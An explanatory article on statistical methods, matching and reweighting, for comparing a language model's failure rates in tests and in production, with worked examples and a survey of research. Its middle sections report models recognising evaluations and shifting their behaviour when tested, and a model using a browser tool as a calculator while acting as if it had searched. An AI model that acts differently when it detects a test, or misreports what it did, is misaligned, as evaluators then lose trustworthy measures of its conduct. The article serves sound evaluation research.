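# Matching and reweighting evaluation prompts to compare a language model's behaviour in tests and in production

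## Why can a test score not be compared directly with a failure rate in production?

Matching and reweighting are statistical methods for comparing two groups that differ in make-up. Matching means pairing members of one group with similar members of the other. Reweighting means counting some members more heavily than others so that one group as a whole resembles the other. Both belong to observational causal inference, a set of methods for estimating effects without a randomised experiment.

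Evaluation prompts are inputs that people write, generate or select to measure a language model's behaviour. Production traffic is what real users and their software send to the model after release. An analyst can count failures in either set, where a failure is whatever behaviour the evaluator wants to catch, such as a harmful answer or an ignored warning. The two failure rates can differ for two reasons. The sets may contain different kinds of prompt (a composition difference), and the model may handle the same request differently in a test than in real use (a context effect).

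Evaluators skew the mix of test prompts on purpose. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the usual pre-release suite as a blend of synthetic, hand-written and real prompts chosen for being difficult, severe or adversarial. One of OpenAI's test sets, Challenging Prompts, consists of production prompts on which earlier models had already misbehaved. Evaluators select prompts this way because some failures are rare in ordinary use. The same researchers found that in about 35 of every 100,000 turns of ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5.4 used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. A representative sample would need nearly 3,000 turns to contain one such case on average. A skewed set finds failures with fewer prompts, but its failure rate is not an estimate of the rate in production.

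The context effect is harder to see. A model that recognises a test may adjust its behaviour to what the evaluator seems to want, as OpenAI wrote in a December 2026 post on measuring alignment, and the test may then overstate or understate misbehaviour in production. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models that met warnings and restrictions during long tasks all did worse in the test than in comparable production situations. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The test and production cases corresponded only roughly, so differences in composition may explain some of the gap.

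### A worked example

Suppose every prompt is one of three types: everyday requests, requests on sensitive subjects, and adversarial requests meant to draw out a harmful response.

| Prompt type | Share of evaluation set | Share of production | Failure rate in evaluation | Failure rate in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 10% | 80% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Sensitive | 20% | 18% | 3% | 3% |
| Adversarial | 70% | 2% | 10% | 12% |

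The raw failure rate in evaluation is 0.10 × 1 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.70 × 10 = 7.7%. In production it is 0.80 × 1.5 + 0.18 × 3 + 0.02 × 12 = 1.98%. The model therefore looks almost four times as safe in production as in the test, even though it fails more often in production on two of the three types of prompt and equally often on the third. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

We can remove the difference in mix by applying the evaluation's failure rates to the production shares: 0.80 × 1 + 0.18 × 3 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.54%. The evaluation would have produced this rate if its prompts had come in production proportions. The production rate of 1.98% is 0.44 points higher than this adjusted rate, though it was 5.72 points lower than the raw evaluation rate. Nearly all of the 0.44 comes from everyday requests, whose failure rate rises by only half a point but which make up four fifths of traffic.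 The failure rate for adversarial requests rises four times as much, but they are so small a share of traffic that they contribute only 0.04 points.

Some notation makes the arithmetic general. Let S record the source of a prompt, with S = 0 for the evaluation set and S = 1 for production. X stands for the measured covariates, meaning whatever features of a prompt the analyst has recorded, such as topic, length or language; in the example X is just the type. U stands for unmeasured cues: anything in the input or the environment from which a model could infer that it is, or is not, in a test, and which the analyst has not recorded. Y is the behaviour, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Write p₀(x) and p₁(x) for the share of prompts with covariates x in evaluation and in production, and r₀(x) and r₁(x) for the failure rates among those prompts. The raw rates are R₀ = Σ p₀(x) r₀(x) and R₁ = Σ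 p₁(x) r₁(x), and the gap between them splits exactly:

R₁ − R₀ = Σ (p₁(x) − p₀(x)) r₀(x) + Σ p₁(x) (r₁(x) − r₀(x))

The sum on the left of the plus sign changes only the mix and comes to 1.54 − 7.7 = −6.16 points. This is the composition difference. The sum on the right changes only the failure rates within each type and comes to 1.98 − 1.54 = +0.44 points. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), a paper on algorithms that lose accuracy when they move to new data, uses the same identity and calls its two parts covariate shift and outcome shift. The neutral name "outcome shift" is useful because the +0.44 equals the context effect only if prompts of the same type are alike in every other respect that matters, and the arithmetic does not guarantee this.

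The split also depends on which set's mix of prompts one uses. Applying the production failure rates to the evaluation shares gives 9.15%, so the outcome shift is 9.15 − 7.7 = 1.45 points, more than three times the earlier figure. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, prefer to compare failure rates on a shared population that weights each kind of case in proportion to p₀(x)p₁(x) / (p₀(x) + p₁(x)), which gives most weight to kinds common in both sets. On that population, the outcome shift in the example is 0.41 points. All three figures are correct, but each is the average change over a different collection of prompts. An estimand, the exact quantity that an analysis sets out to estimate, therefore has to include the population it refers to.

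A production failure rate also applies only to a particular product and period. The traffic that Williams and colleagues analysed excluded business accounts, API use, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files, so their production rates don't cover those uses. Misbehaviour rates also changed while a single model was in use. For the median category, they changed more during that time than between one model and its successor, though changes to system prompts complicate the comparison. User prompts drift after release too. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) studies this drift and cautions that defining it is not trivial for very large bodies of natural language.

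### A forecast and an effect

The figure of 1.54% can serve two purposes, and they rest on different assumptions.

A company deciding whether to release a model wants to forecast R₁, the rate at which the model will fail in production. It has evaluation results for the new model and a sample of recent traffic that shows the mix p₁(x), but no production failures, because the model has not been released. Its forecast is the reweighted evaluation rate, 1.54%. Someone who doubts whether tests are informative wants to know the context effect instead, which is how much more or less often the model fails on a fixed request because the request arrives in production rather than in a test. Estimating this effect requires recorded behaviour from both tests and production. The estimate is 1.98 − 1.54 = 0.44 points, which is also the error in the company's forecast.

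The notation of potential outcomes shows where the two purposes part. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, use it for engineering decisions about language models, such as which of several models should answer a query. They write X for the context, A for the choice and Y for the outcome; here the source S takes the place of A. For any one request, let Y(0) be the model's behaviour if it met that request in the evaluation context and Y(1) its behaviour if it met the request in production. Ordinary logs hold only one of the two. The average context effect over production requests is

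τ = E(Y(1) − Y(0) | S = 1),

where E stands for an average and the bar means "among". Positive values of τ mean more failures in production.

Now take the observed gap r₁(x) − r₀(x) within one type of prompt. It always consists of two parts:

r₁(x) − r₀(x) = E(Y(1) − Y(0) | S = 1, X = x) + (E(Y(0) | S = 1, X = x) − E(Y(0) | S = 0, X = x))

The part before the plus sign is the context effect for production requests of type x. The part after it, the hidden difference, is how much more often those production requests would have failed than evaluation prompts of the same type if the model had received both in the test. Forecasting by reweighting puts r₀(x) in place of r₁(x), so it assumes that, given X, the context effect and the hidden difference are both zero or cancel out. Estimating the context effect requires only that the hidden difference be zero, which means X must capture every other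 relevant way in which the prompts differ.

The half-point rise in the failure rate on everyday requests could have several explanations. The model may perform slightly worse with real users. Or it may behave identically in both places, but real everyday requests are longer and messier than the ones evaluators write, and would have failed at 1.5% anywhere. Or the real requests may be hard enough to raise the failure rate by a full point, while being in production lowers it by half a point. All three would produce the same table. Accepting a context effect of 0.44 also means giving up the assumption behind the forecast of 1.54%.

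### The assumptions behind the effect

Reading the 0.44 as a context effect takes three assumptions: no hidden confounding given X, overlap, and a well-defined contrast.

Hidden confounding is bias from an unmeasured difference between the groups that also affects the behaviour. If there is none, production requests would have failed in the test exactly as often as evaluation prompts with the same measured covariates did. This condition is written Y(0) ⫫ S | X, where ⫫ means "is independent of". Prompt difficulty is an obvious source of hidden confounding. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a router that sends harder queries to a larger model, which makes the larger model look worse than it is. Evaluators can similarly make the evaluation set harder by collecting prompts on which earlier models failed, and matching on topic and length may not remove this difference. Unmeasured cues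 U can also cause confounding. If evaluation prompts have a suspiciously tidy phrasing that X does not record, a production request of the same type would lack that phrasing when run in the test, so r₀(x) no longer shows how the request would have performed there.

Overlap means that every kind of production prompt has a nonzero chance of appearing in the evaluation set, that is, P(S = 0 | X = x) > 0 wherever p₁(x) > 0. Without it, some production prompts have no r₀(x) to compare with r₁(x). As Cai and colleagues stress, the two failure rates can be compared only on covariate values that both sets contain. The worked example meets this condition, but with few everyday requests. Of 1,000 evaluation prompts, only 100 would be everyday requests, and at a failure rate of 1% we would expect one of them to fail. That one failure would account for 0.80 percentage points of the reweighted 1.54% failure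 rate.

The contrast between test and production is well defined if each term refers to one definite way of presenting a request, or if the variants within each make no difference to behaviour. The logged behaviour Y is then the potential outcome for the context in which it was recorded, so Y = Y(0) when S = 0 and Y = Y(1) when S = 1.

These assumptions let us derive the rate at which production requests would have failed in the test, E(Y(0) | S = 1). Grouping those requests by covariates gives Σ p₁(x) E(Y(0) | S = 1, X = x). Because we assume no hidden confounding, we can replace S = 1 with S = 0 in each expectation. Because the contrast is well defined, Y(0) equals the observed Y for evaluation prompts, and its average at each x is r₀(x). Overlap ensures that r₀(x) exists for every x in the sum. The rate is therefore Σ p₁(x) r₀(x), or 1.54%, and subtracting it from R₁ gives τ.

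An analyst can check the data for overlap, but no amount of logged data can confirm that there is no hidden confounding. Frauen and colleagues illustrate the general problem with an automated judge that favours long answers. Judging more examples makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

### "Being an evaluation prompt" as a treatment

Causal inference developed around treatments that somebody could give or withhold, such as a drug. "Being an evaluation prompt" does not fit this description well, because an evaluation prompt differs from a production prompt in its wording, its format, the available tools and the environment in which those tools operate, often all at once, and no single decision adds or removes all of these differences.

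Williams and colleagues showed how easily tests can be distinguished from real use. They asked separate instances of GPT-5.2 to classify complete records of that model's work as one or the other. The instances labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the evaluation records as tests, depending on the test suite, compared with 5.38% of the production conversations. Their written reasoning suggested that they relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py.

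An analyst has to decide whether to record that file name in X. Recording it limits the comparison to prompts that ask for a solution.py, and production may contain hardly any, so overlap suffers. Leaving it out makes its influence part of the estimated context effect, which may be what the analyst wants if the question is how tests in their present form distort behaviour. But tasks with a solution.py may also be harder, and then the estimate mixes the difficulty of the task with the influence of the setting. The choice depends on which contrast the analyst wants to estimate, and it cannot be made from the data alone.

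One solution is to define a narrower treatment. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) keep the task the same and change a single clause, which says that the task is part of an internal safety evaluation, that a user sent it in a live interaction, or that it is a standalone request. The surrounding text and the speaker's role stay fixed, so the model never receives the task as a higher-priority system instruction in one version and as a user's request in another. This contrast is much better defined than "evaluation against production", but it is also smaller, because a clause about live users does not supply real tools or a real codebase.

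The effect of presenting a prompt as a test can depend on what the model takes the test to be for. In an experiment by Hsu and Arnesen, telling the model that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance. Telling it what the evaluation was for raised performance substantially when the stated objective was correct and lowered it substantially when the objective was wrong. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that the open model Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its written reasoning treated a prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the prompt as a test of its boundaries. This is an association in one model on one dataset. Still, if different kinds of "test" shift behaviour in opposite directions, an average context effect near zero could hide two large effects that cancel out.

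### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, whether or not it says so or acts on it. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* also includes the change in behaviour in its definition. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, define it only as a capability, leaving aside whether a model tends to use it. The narrower definition is better for measuring a context effect because it does not assume that awareness changes behaviour.

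Li and colleagues showed twelve models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test record receives a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. The composition of the records also affected the scores. About 11% of the variation was accounted for by which model had produced the real-use records, although this has nothing to do with whether a record is a test.

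A model's written remarks about being tested are a poor guide to whether it can detect a test. Li and colleagues treat the rate of such remarks as a lower bound on awareness. They cite earlier work in which models without a reasoning stage made these remarks less than 1% of the time but did not obviously behave as if unaware. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activations of several models and found that each had a layer where a simple linear classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's view that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. The notation includes U because a model may respond to cues that no analyst has listed.

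A context effect can also occur without awareness. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* describes a model that takes a realistic cybersecurity test for real work but acts differently in its eventual job because the test modelled the job badly. OpenAI uses a related term, metagaming, for reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen, which a model can also do in production.

### Running the same request twice

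The problem is easier than its medical counterpart in one respect. A patient who took a drug on Monday cannot also have gone without it on Monday, so a medical researcher compares different people, or the same person at different times, after the treatment may have changed them. A language model with fixed weights carries nothing over from one separate run to the next, so an analyst can often give it the same request in both contexts and observe a draw of Y(0) and a draw of Y(1). Topic, difficulty and every unrecorded feature of the wording are then identical on both sides, and the analyst does not need to adjust for X.

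Burnat and Davidson held the task constant and varied the frame. Their pilot worded each of 20 tasks in two ways, placed each wording in the three frames and drew seven responses every time, for 840 responses per model. They drew repeated responses because a model's output varies from draw to draw. They used two wordings because models also react to changes of phrase unrelated to testing, and a difference between frames means little if responses to two paraphrases differ as much. A model may also recognise a published test item from its training data. Burnat and Davidson accept that no experiment on behaviour can prove that a model changed its behaviour because it believed, in any strong, intentional sense, that it was being tested.

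Rerunning also has practical limits. Logs of real conversations are private, and usually only the developer has them. A request to an agent may depend on a repository or an account whose state nobody saved. Williams and colleagues regenerated replies to real ChatGPT conversations and traced most of their largest forecasting errors to differences between the rerun environment and the live one. When a rerun is impossible or doesn't reproduce the live conditions closely enough, the analyst has different prompts in the two contexts and must decide which of them are similar enough to compare.

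## How are evaluation prompts matched to similar production prompts?

The most common way to match production prompts with evaluation prompts, propensity-score matching, has seven steps:

1. Choose the covariates X, the features on which paired prompts should agree.
2. Convert the text into numbers. An embedding model, a neural network trained for this purpose, represents each prompt as a list of numbers (its embedding), so that texts of similar content lie close together. Length, language and other simple features can go alongside the embedding.
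3. Pool the two sets and fit a classifier that predicts from X whether a prompt came from production. Its output is an estimate of the propensity score, e(x) = P(S = 1 | X = x).
4. Take the logit of each score, log(e / (1 − e)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1.
5. Pair each production prompt with an evaluation prompt whose logit lies within a fixed distance, the caliper.
6. Discard the production prompts that have no partner within the caliper. The result then describes only the requests that remain.
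7. Compare the failure rates on the two sides.

In the worked example with three types of prompt, a sample of 1,000 prompts from each source would give scores of 0.89 for everyday requests, 0.47 for sensitive ones and 0.03 for adversarial ones. The corresponding logits are 2.08, −0.11 and −3.56. Each logit equals the logarithm of p₁(x) / p₀(x) plus a constant that depends on the sizes of the two samples. A larger sample of traffic therefore raises every logit by the same amount and leaves the distances between prompts unchanged.

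### Setting the caliper

Without a caliper, every production prompt is matched to the nearest evaluation prompt, however far away it is. Austin (2010), in *Optimal caliper widths for propensity-score matching when estimating differences in means*, recommends a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations of the logit. If the logits have a standard deviation of 1.5, the caliper is 0.3, so a production prompt with a logit of 0.4 may match an evaluation prompt at 0.2 or 0.6, but not one at 0.9.

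Austin matched on the logit because it is more likely than the score to be normally distributed. The logit also separates prompts that look almost identical on the score. Scores of 0.98 and 0.998 differ by only 0.018, but the first means 49 production prompts for every similar evaluation prompt in the pool and the second means 499. Their logits, 3.9 and 6.2, are much too far apart to match. Software may apply the caliper to the score instead of the logit, so it is worth checking which one a program uses. The example R code in *An Introductory Tutorial on Propensity Score Matching in RStudio* sets the width with the single instruction "caliper = 0.2".

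The recommendation comes from simulations in which Austin generated data sets of 10,000 subjects with ten covariates and tried calipers from 0.05 to 2.5 standard deviations. A narrower caliper makes the pairs more alike but leaves fewer of them, so the estimate has less bias and more random error. When at least some covariates were continuous, a width at or near 0.2 minimised the mean squared error, which combines bias and random error, and removed at least 98% of the bias in the unadjusted comparison. When all ten covariates were yes-or-no variables, the width made little difference. For prompts, 0.2 is a sensible starting point but not an established optimum, because the simulated data had no unmeasured confounders and only ten covariates, while an embedding has hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

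Matching also tends to work better when there are more candidates to choose from. *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) describes matching as drawing a modest control group from a large reservoir, and reports simulations in which the two groups began one standard deviation apart. Matching 50 treated units to a reservoir of 100 controls removed 67 to 69% of the initial bias, and a reservoir of 200 raised this to about 90%. Analysts of prompts are often in the opposite position, with millions of production prompts and a few thousand evaluation prompts.

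Researchers could instead look for a production partner for each evaluation prompt. Good partners would be easier to find, but the average would then reflect the evaluation set's mix of prompts. In the worked example, this changes the average from 0.44 to 1.45 percentage points.

### Choosing the pairs and comparing them

Several sets of pairs can satisfy the same caliper. Suppose the caliper is 0.3, production prompts A and B have logits of 0.4 and 0.1, and the only nearby evaluation prompts have logits of 0.3 and 0.65. A greedy algorithm goes through the production prompts one at a time and matches each to its nearest free partner. If it starts with A, it matches A to the prompt at 0.3, and the only prompt left for B is 0.55 away, outside the caliper. An optimal algorithm considers all the pairs together, so it matches A to 0.65 and B to 0.3, which keeps both production prompts in the comparison.

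The analyst must also decide whether to allow an evaluation prompt in more than one pair. In the worked example, 100 of the 1,000 evaluation prompts are everyday requests, compared with 800 of the 1,000 production prompts. If each evaluation prompt can be used only once, exact matching by type yields 100 everyday pairs, 180 sensitive pairs and 20 adversarial pairs. The average gap in failure rates over these 300 pairs is 0.30 points. If evaluation prompts can be reused, all 1,000 production prompts are matched and the gap is again 0.44 points, but each everyday evaluation prompt, along with any failure on it, is then counted eight times on average.

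With one-to-one pairs, the comparison depends only on the pairs in which the model failed on exactly one of the two prompts. Suppose that in 500 pairs the model failed only on the production prompt 14 times and only on the evaluation prompt 9 times. The difference in failure rates is (14 − 9) / 500, or 1 percentage point. Its standard error is √(14 + 9 − (14 − 9)² / 500) / 500, or about 0.96 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.9 to 2.9 points. When failures are rare, even 500 good pairs leave the difference very uncertain. The standard error formula assumes that no prompt appears in more than one pair, so reused prompts require a different calculation.

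### Why a single number can replace many covariates

It is not obvious that prompts with the same score should be comparable, because the score compresses everything in X into one number. Rosenbaum and Rubin's justification is the balancing-score theorem. Among prompts with the same propensity score, the covariates have the same distribution in production as in the evaluation set:

X ⫫ S | e(X)

More generally, they call a function b(x) a balancing score if X and S are independent given b(X). They prove that b(x) is a balancing score exactly when its value determines e(x). The full list of covariates is therefore the most detailed balancing score, and the propensity score e(x) is the coarsest.

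To prove this, we need to show that once we know b, the rest of X doesn't help predict a prompt's source, so that P(S = 1 | X, b(X)) = P(S = 1 | b(X)). The left side is e(X), because b is calculated from X. The right side is the average of e(X) over all prompts with the same value of b. If b determines e, those prompts all have the same propensity score, so the average is also e(X). Conversely, if b has the same value for two kinds of prompt with different propensity scores, knowing the kind still helps predict the source, so b is not a balancing score.

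Rosenbaum and Rubin also prove that if there is no hidden confounding given X, and overlap holds, then both conditions also hold given e(X) alone. Given X, the behaviour Y(0) carries no information about the source, so P(S = 1 | Y(0), X) = e(X). Averaging over prompts with the same score leaves that score unchanged. Evaluation prompts with a given score can therefore be used to estimate how often production prompts with that score would have failed in the test.

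The theorem makes groups comparable, but it does not make the two prompts in a pair alike. Suppose the pool contains two kinds of prompt:

| Kind of prompt | In the evaluation set | In production | Propensity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style coding question | 40 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Medical query | 80 | 20 | 0.2 |

Both kinds have a score of 0.2, so a medical query from production may be paired with a coding question from the evaluation set. If we pick partners at random among prompts with this score, four in nine pairs will match a medical query with a coding question. On average, the two groups still have the same mix, because two thirds of the prompts on each side are medical. If the model fails on 2% of the coding questions and 8% of the medical queries in the test, the matched evaluation prompts have an expected failure rate of 6%, the same rate the production prompts would have had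 in the test.

This agreement holds only on average. Of 30 matched evaluation prompts, 20 should be medical queries, but a given draw could easily contain 17 or 23. Reading individual pairs also becomes uninformative, because comparing the model's answers to a medical query and a coding question doesn't show how a test changed its handling of the medical query.

The theorem also concerns the true score, but an analyst has only a classifier's estimate. Rosenbaum and Rubin show that an estimate can work well in practice. They compared heart patients who received bypass surgery with patients who received drugs, using 74 covariates. They divided 1,515 patients into five equal bands by estimated score, rather than forming pairs, and compared the two treatments within each band. The F statistic measures how far the two groups differ relative to chance variation, and is typically near 1 when only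 chance separates them. Its median fell from 10.9 to 0.2.

### Matching on the text itself

To make the two prompts in a pair more alike, an analyst can match directly on the covariates instead of the propensity score. With embeddings, a common measure is cosine distance, 1 − u·v / (|u||v|), which depends only on the angle between the two embeddings u and v, not on their lengths. A medical query is then matched to another medical query if the evaluation set contains one. However, the distance depends on every coordinate, including those unrelated to where a prompt came from or how likely the model is to fail on it.

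The Mahalanobis distance between two prompts with covariate vectors u and v is √((u − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − v)), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the covariates. It puts the covariates on a common scale and avoids counting correlated ones twice. It works best with few covariates. The matrix for a 1,000-coordinate embedding has about half a million distinct entries, and the analyst cannot invert an estimate of it from fewer than 1,000 prompts without further assumptions. Rosenbaum and Rubin also found that if one covariate marks a rare event, Mahalanobis matching may give so much weight to matching it exactly that it matches the other covariates badly. Propensity scores can balance such a covariate across the groups without matching it in every pair.

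Coarsened exact matching divides each covariate into broad categories and compares only prompts that fall into the same category on every covariate. The categories are easy to explain, and the analyst decides directly how much difference to tolerate between matched prompts. But the number of combinations grows quickly with each added covariate. Ten languages, twenty topics, four bands of length and three bands for the number of turns make 2,400 combinations, and many evaluation sets have fewer prompts than that.

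Combining methods is often more practical. An analyst can require exact agreement on language and broad topic, then match on the propensity score within each language-topic group. The balancing theorem covers this case because it holds for any function of the covariates that determines the propensity score, including the score combined with language and topic. The analyst can then use cosine distance to choose among the candidates within the caliper.

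### The dispute over matching on the score

King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, argue against matching on propensity scores because it resembles, at best, a completely randomised experiment, in which chance assigns each unit to a group and the covariates agree only on average. Matching directly on covariates can come closer to a fully blocked experiment, in which the experimenter groups units with identical covariates and then randomises within each group. Blocking leaves no difference in the measured covariates, so it usually gives a more precise estimate.

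They also make the stronger claim that tightening the caliper can make a sample worse, which they call the PSM paradox. Once the remaining units have nearly equal scores, the small differences between those scores are almost useless for judging which pairs are alike, so discarding the pairs with the largest differences amounts to discarding units at random. Random discarding can unbalance a sample. Suppose a balanced sample has one coding question and one medical query from each source, and we delete one prompt at random from each. Half the time, this leaves a coding question from one source and a medical query from the other, so the sample is no longer balanced.

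King and Nielsen simulated data with two covariates and a true effect of 2, then estimated the effect with 512 different regression models at each caliper. As they tightened the caliper, the models' estimates at first converged under both propensity score matching and Mahalanobis matching. With further tightening, the estimates kept converging under Mahalanobis matching but diverged again under propensity score matching. King and Nielsen also reanalysed two published data sets, one on civic education in Kenya and one on sudden cuts in foreign aid. In both, imbalance grew as soon as they started tightening the caliper on the propensity score.

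*Why Propensity Scores Should Be Used for Matching* (Jann, 2017) defends propensity score matching against an earlier version of King and Nielsen's paper. One reply is that their measure of imbalance, the average distance from each unit to its nearest counterpart in the other group, tends to grow whenever a sample shrinks, even if the groups differ only by chance. Chance differences make an estimate noisier, but they don't push it systematically in one direction. Another reply is that King and Nielsen turn disagreement between models into bias by assuming that a researcher reports the largest of the 512 estimates. An analyst who chooses the covariates, the caliper and the model before looking at any failures avoids this bias.

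These replies weaken the claim that score matching is inherently biased, but they don't justify a caliper so narrow that it discards prompts without making the rest more comparable. King and Nielsen accept the balancing theorem and do not object to using the score for weighting or stratification. They also grant that score matching reduces imbalance when the groups differ greatly at the start, though they consider such data poorly suited to causal inference by any method.

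Evaluation and production prompts usually differ substantially before matching, so the first rounds of score matching should reduce the imbalance. The risk arises in later rounds, or sooner if the analyst has already matched exactly on topic and language. King and Nielsen recommend plotting the remaining imbalance against the number of discarded prompts to see when further tightening stops helping.

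### What happens when the things to match are texts

Political scientists faced this problem before language model evaluators did. In *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching*, Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen (2020) studied, among other things, how censorship affects Chinese social media users. Censored users write about different subjects from other users, so a direct comparison would mix the effect of censorship with the effect of subject matter. They therefore looked for similar users who had written nearly identical posts, of which the censors had removed only one, and compared what the users did afterwards. An evaluator similarly hopes to find pairs of nearly identical requests, one from a test and one from production.

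Topical inverse regression matching uses a statistical topic model to estimate how much of each text belongs to each topic. It then matches texts on these shares and on the estimated probability that a text with those words received the treatment. Matching on topics makes the pairs easier to interpret, while matching on the probability also accounts for differences in wording between the groups within a topic. For prompts, the probability would separate a medical question in a patient's own words from one phrased like a licensing exam, although both concern medicine.

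Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2018), in *Matching with Text Data*, tested how much the choice of matching method matters. They combined 26 text representations with five distance measures to make 130 procedures, and used each to match 1,796 Fox News articles with 1,565 CNN articles. Thirteen procedures found no pairs, and the others found between 41 and 1,605 each. Together they produced 30,647 different pairs, and 23,737 of these (77%) were each found by only one procedure. Two reasonable analysts could therefore compare almost entirely different articles. An evaluator should repeat the comparison of failure rates with several representations and check whether the result holds.

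Mozer and colleagues then asked people to judge the matches by reading both articles in a pair and rating their similarity from 0 (unrelated) to 10 (about the same event). About nine people rated each of 505 sampled pairs. Representations that preserved specific keywords were important for good matches. Texts with similar counts of each word usually share names and details as well as a topic, while similar topic shares may reflect only a common topic.

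That result depends on the task. Names are good for matching news stories because they identify the event a story covers, but two prompts can share every name and still differ in whether the user asks for a summary or for help with a crime. The experiment also used averages of word vectors as embeddings, a much older technique than current embedding models, so the methods may rank differently with newer embeddings. The experiment's design is easier to reuse. An evaluator can show readers pairs of prompts, without the model's responses or any label of their source, and ask whether the two contain the same request and look equally hard.

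A general-purpose embedding places texts by overall similarity, but confounding comes only from features that differ between the two sources and also affect failure. *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* (2019) discusses fitting the embedding to the causal question instead. For prompts, this could mean training the embedding to keep only information that predicts the source and the failure. However, this training uses the failure data, and King and Nielsen note that specialists uniformly advise against consulting the outcome during matching because it lets a researcher steer the result. Training the embedding on one part of the data and comparing failure rates on another reduces this risk.

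### Which features to match on

A covariate should describe the prompt as it was before the model responded. Rosenbaum and Rubin likewise define covariates as measurements made before treatment is assigned. For prompts, the natural candidates are the content of the request, its language, length and difficulty, and the number of turns in the conversation. These can all affect the chance of failure, and they tend to differ between evaluation sets and production.

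The model's response is an outcome, so it is not a covariate to match on. Suppose a model refuses 30% of sensitive requests in tests and 10% in production, and that in both settings it gives harmful answers to 10% of the requests it doesn't refuse. Its failure rate across all sensitive requests is then 7% in tests and 9% in production. An analyst who matches on whether the model refused will find no gap, although the context changed the failure rate by two percentage points. Matching on response length, tone or any remark the model makes about being tested causes the same problem.

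The model's own failure rate can't be used to measure a prompt's difficulty, because it is the outcome being compared. An analyst could instead have people rate the prompts, or run an older model on both sets in one fixed environment and use its failure rate as the covariate. This has to be a new run. If evaluators selected a prompt because an earlier model had failed on it, that failure may have been due to chance, and counting it would make the prompt look harder than it is.

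In a multi-turn conversation, users respond to the model's earlier replies, so the number of turns and the later messages may already reflect how the model behaved. If the analyst wants the effect of context on the whole conversation, only the opening message and what preceded it are safe to match on. If the analyst wants only the effect on the next reply, the whole history up to that point is part of the input and belongs in X. This second analysis leaves out any effect that context had through earlier replies.

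Adding every available feature can also cause problems. King and Nielsen suggest including any variable known to affect either the treatment or the outcome, but according to *Propensity Scores*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, variables that predict the treatment without controlling for confounding can bias the estimate. For example, production software might add a timestamp to every log entry without passing it to the model. The timestamp would identify the source perfectly but have no influence on failure. Including it would push every score to 0 or 1 and leave no prompts to match, so high accuracy does not show that a propensity model is good.

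Exam format, such as a multiple-choice layout, raises the same problem as the file name solution.py, because it is part of both the request and the test context. Suppose a model fails on 5% of coding evaluation prompts, all in exam format, and on 4% of free-form coding requests in production. The exam tasks may be harder, adding one percentage point to the failure rate. Or their difficulty may add two points, while the model's recognition that it is being tested removes one. Matching on topic and length cannot distinguish these explanations.

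Matching on format as well removes format's effect on difficulty, but it also removes most of the model's reaction to format. If the model recognises tests mainly by their format, the gap between its behaviour on matched test and production prompts could be close to zero even though the test distorts behaviour badly. An analyst can report the gap with and without matching on format, but the difference between the two figures mixes the effects of difficulty and test recognition. It also reflects the loss of production requests that don't look like exams.

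Matching on embeddings can match prompts by format without the analyst noticing, because embeddings encode layout and phrasing along with subject matter. To leave format out, the analyst could have a language model restate every prompt as a plain description of the task, then embed the descriptions. A question with four lettered options and a student's rambling message might both become "find the derivative of a product of two functions". Restating can also remove details that make one prompt harder than the other, so someone still has to read a sample of the matched originals.

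## How does reweighting make an evaluation set stand in for production traffic?

In the worked example, matching with reuse counted each everyday evaluation prompt eight times on average. Reweighting applies this factor of eight directly. The analyst forms no pairs and discards nothing, but multiplies each evaluation result by an importance weight,

w(x) = p₁(x) / p₀(x),

which is how many times as common prompts with covariates x are in production as in the evaluation set. Everyday prompts get a weight of 8, sensitive ones 0.9 and adversarial ones about 0.03.

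### The weighting identity

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, derived weights of this form for fitting a statistical model to a sample whose mix of covariates differs from the population's, as often happens in surveys. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the outcome for a given input does not. For prompts, this means r₁(x) = r₀(x): the model fails equally often on prompts with the same covariates wherever they come from. The production failure rate then follows from evaluation results alone:

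R₁ = Σ p₁(x) r₁(x)

= Σ p₁(x) r₀(x)

= Σ p₀(x) (p₁(x) / p₀(x)) r₀(x)

= E(w(X) Y | S = 0)

The second line replaces the production failure rates with those from the evaluation. The third multiplies and divides by p₀(x), which requires overlap. The result is an ordinary average over evaluation prompts, with each outcome multiplied by its weight.

Only the second line makes a claim about the model's behaviour. The forecast of 1.54% depends on this assumption, and the analyst can't drop it. Huang, Smola and colleagues, in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, call the general problem unsolvable, because if outcomes given x may differ arbitrarily between two populations, we can learn nothing about one from data on the other.

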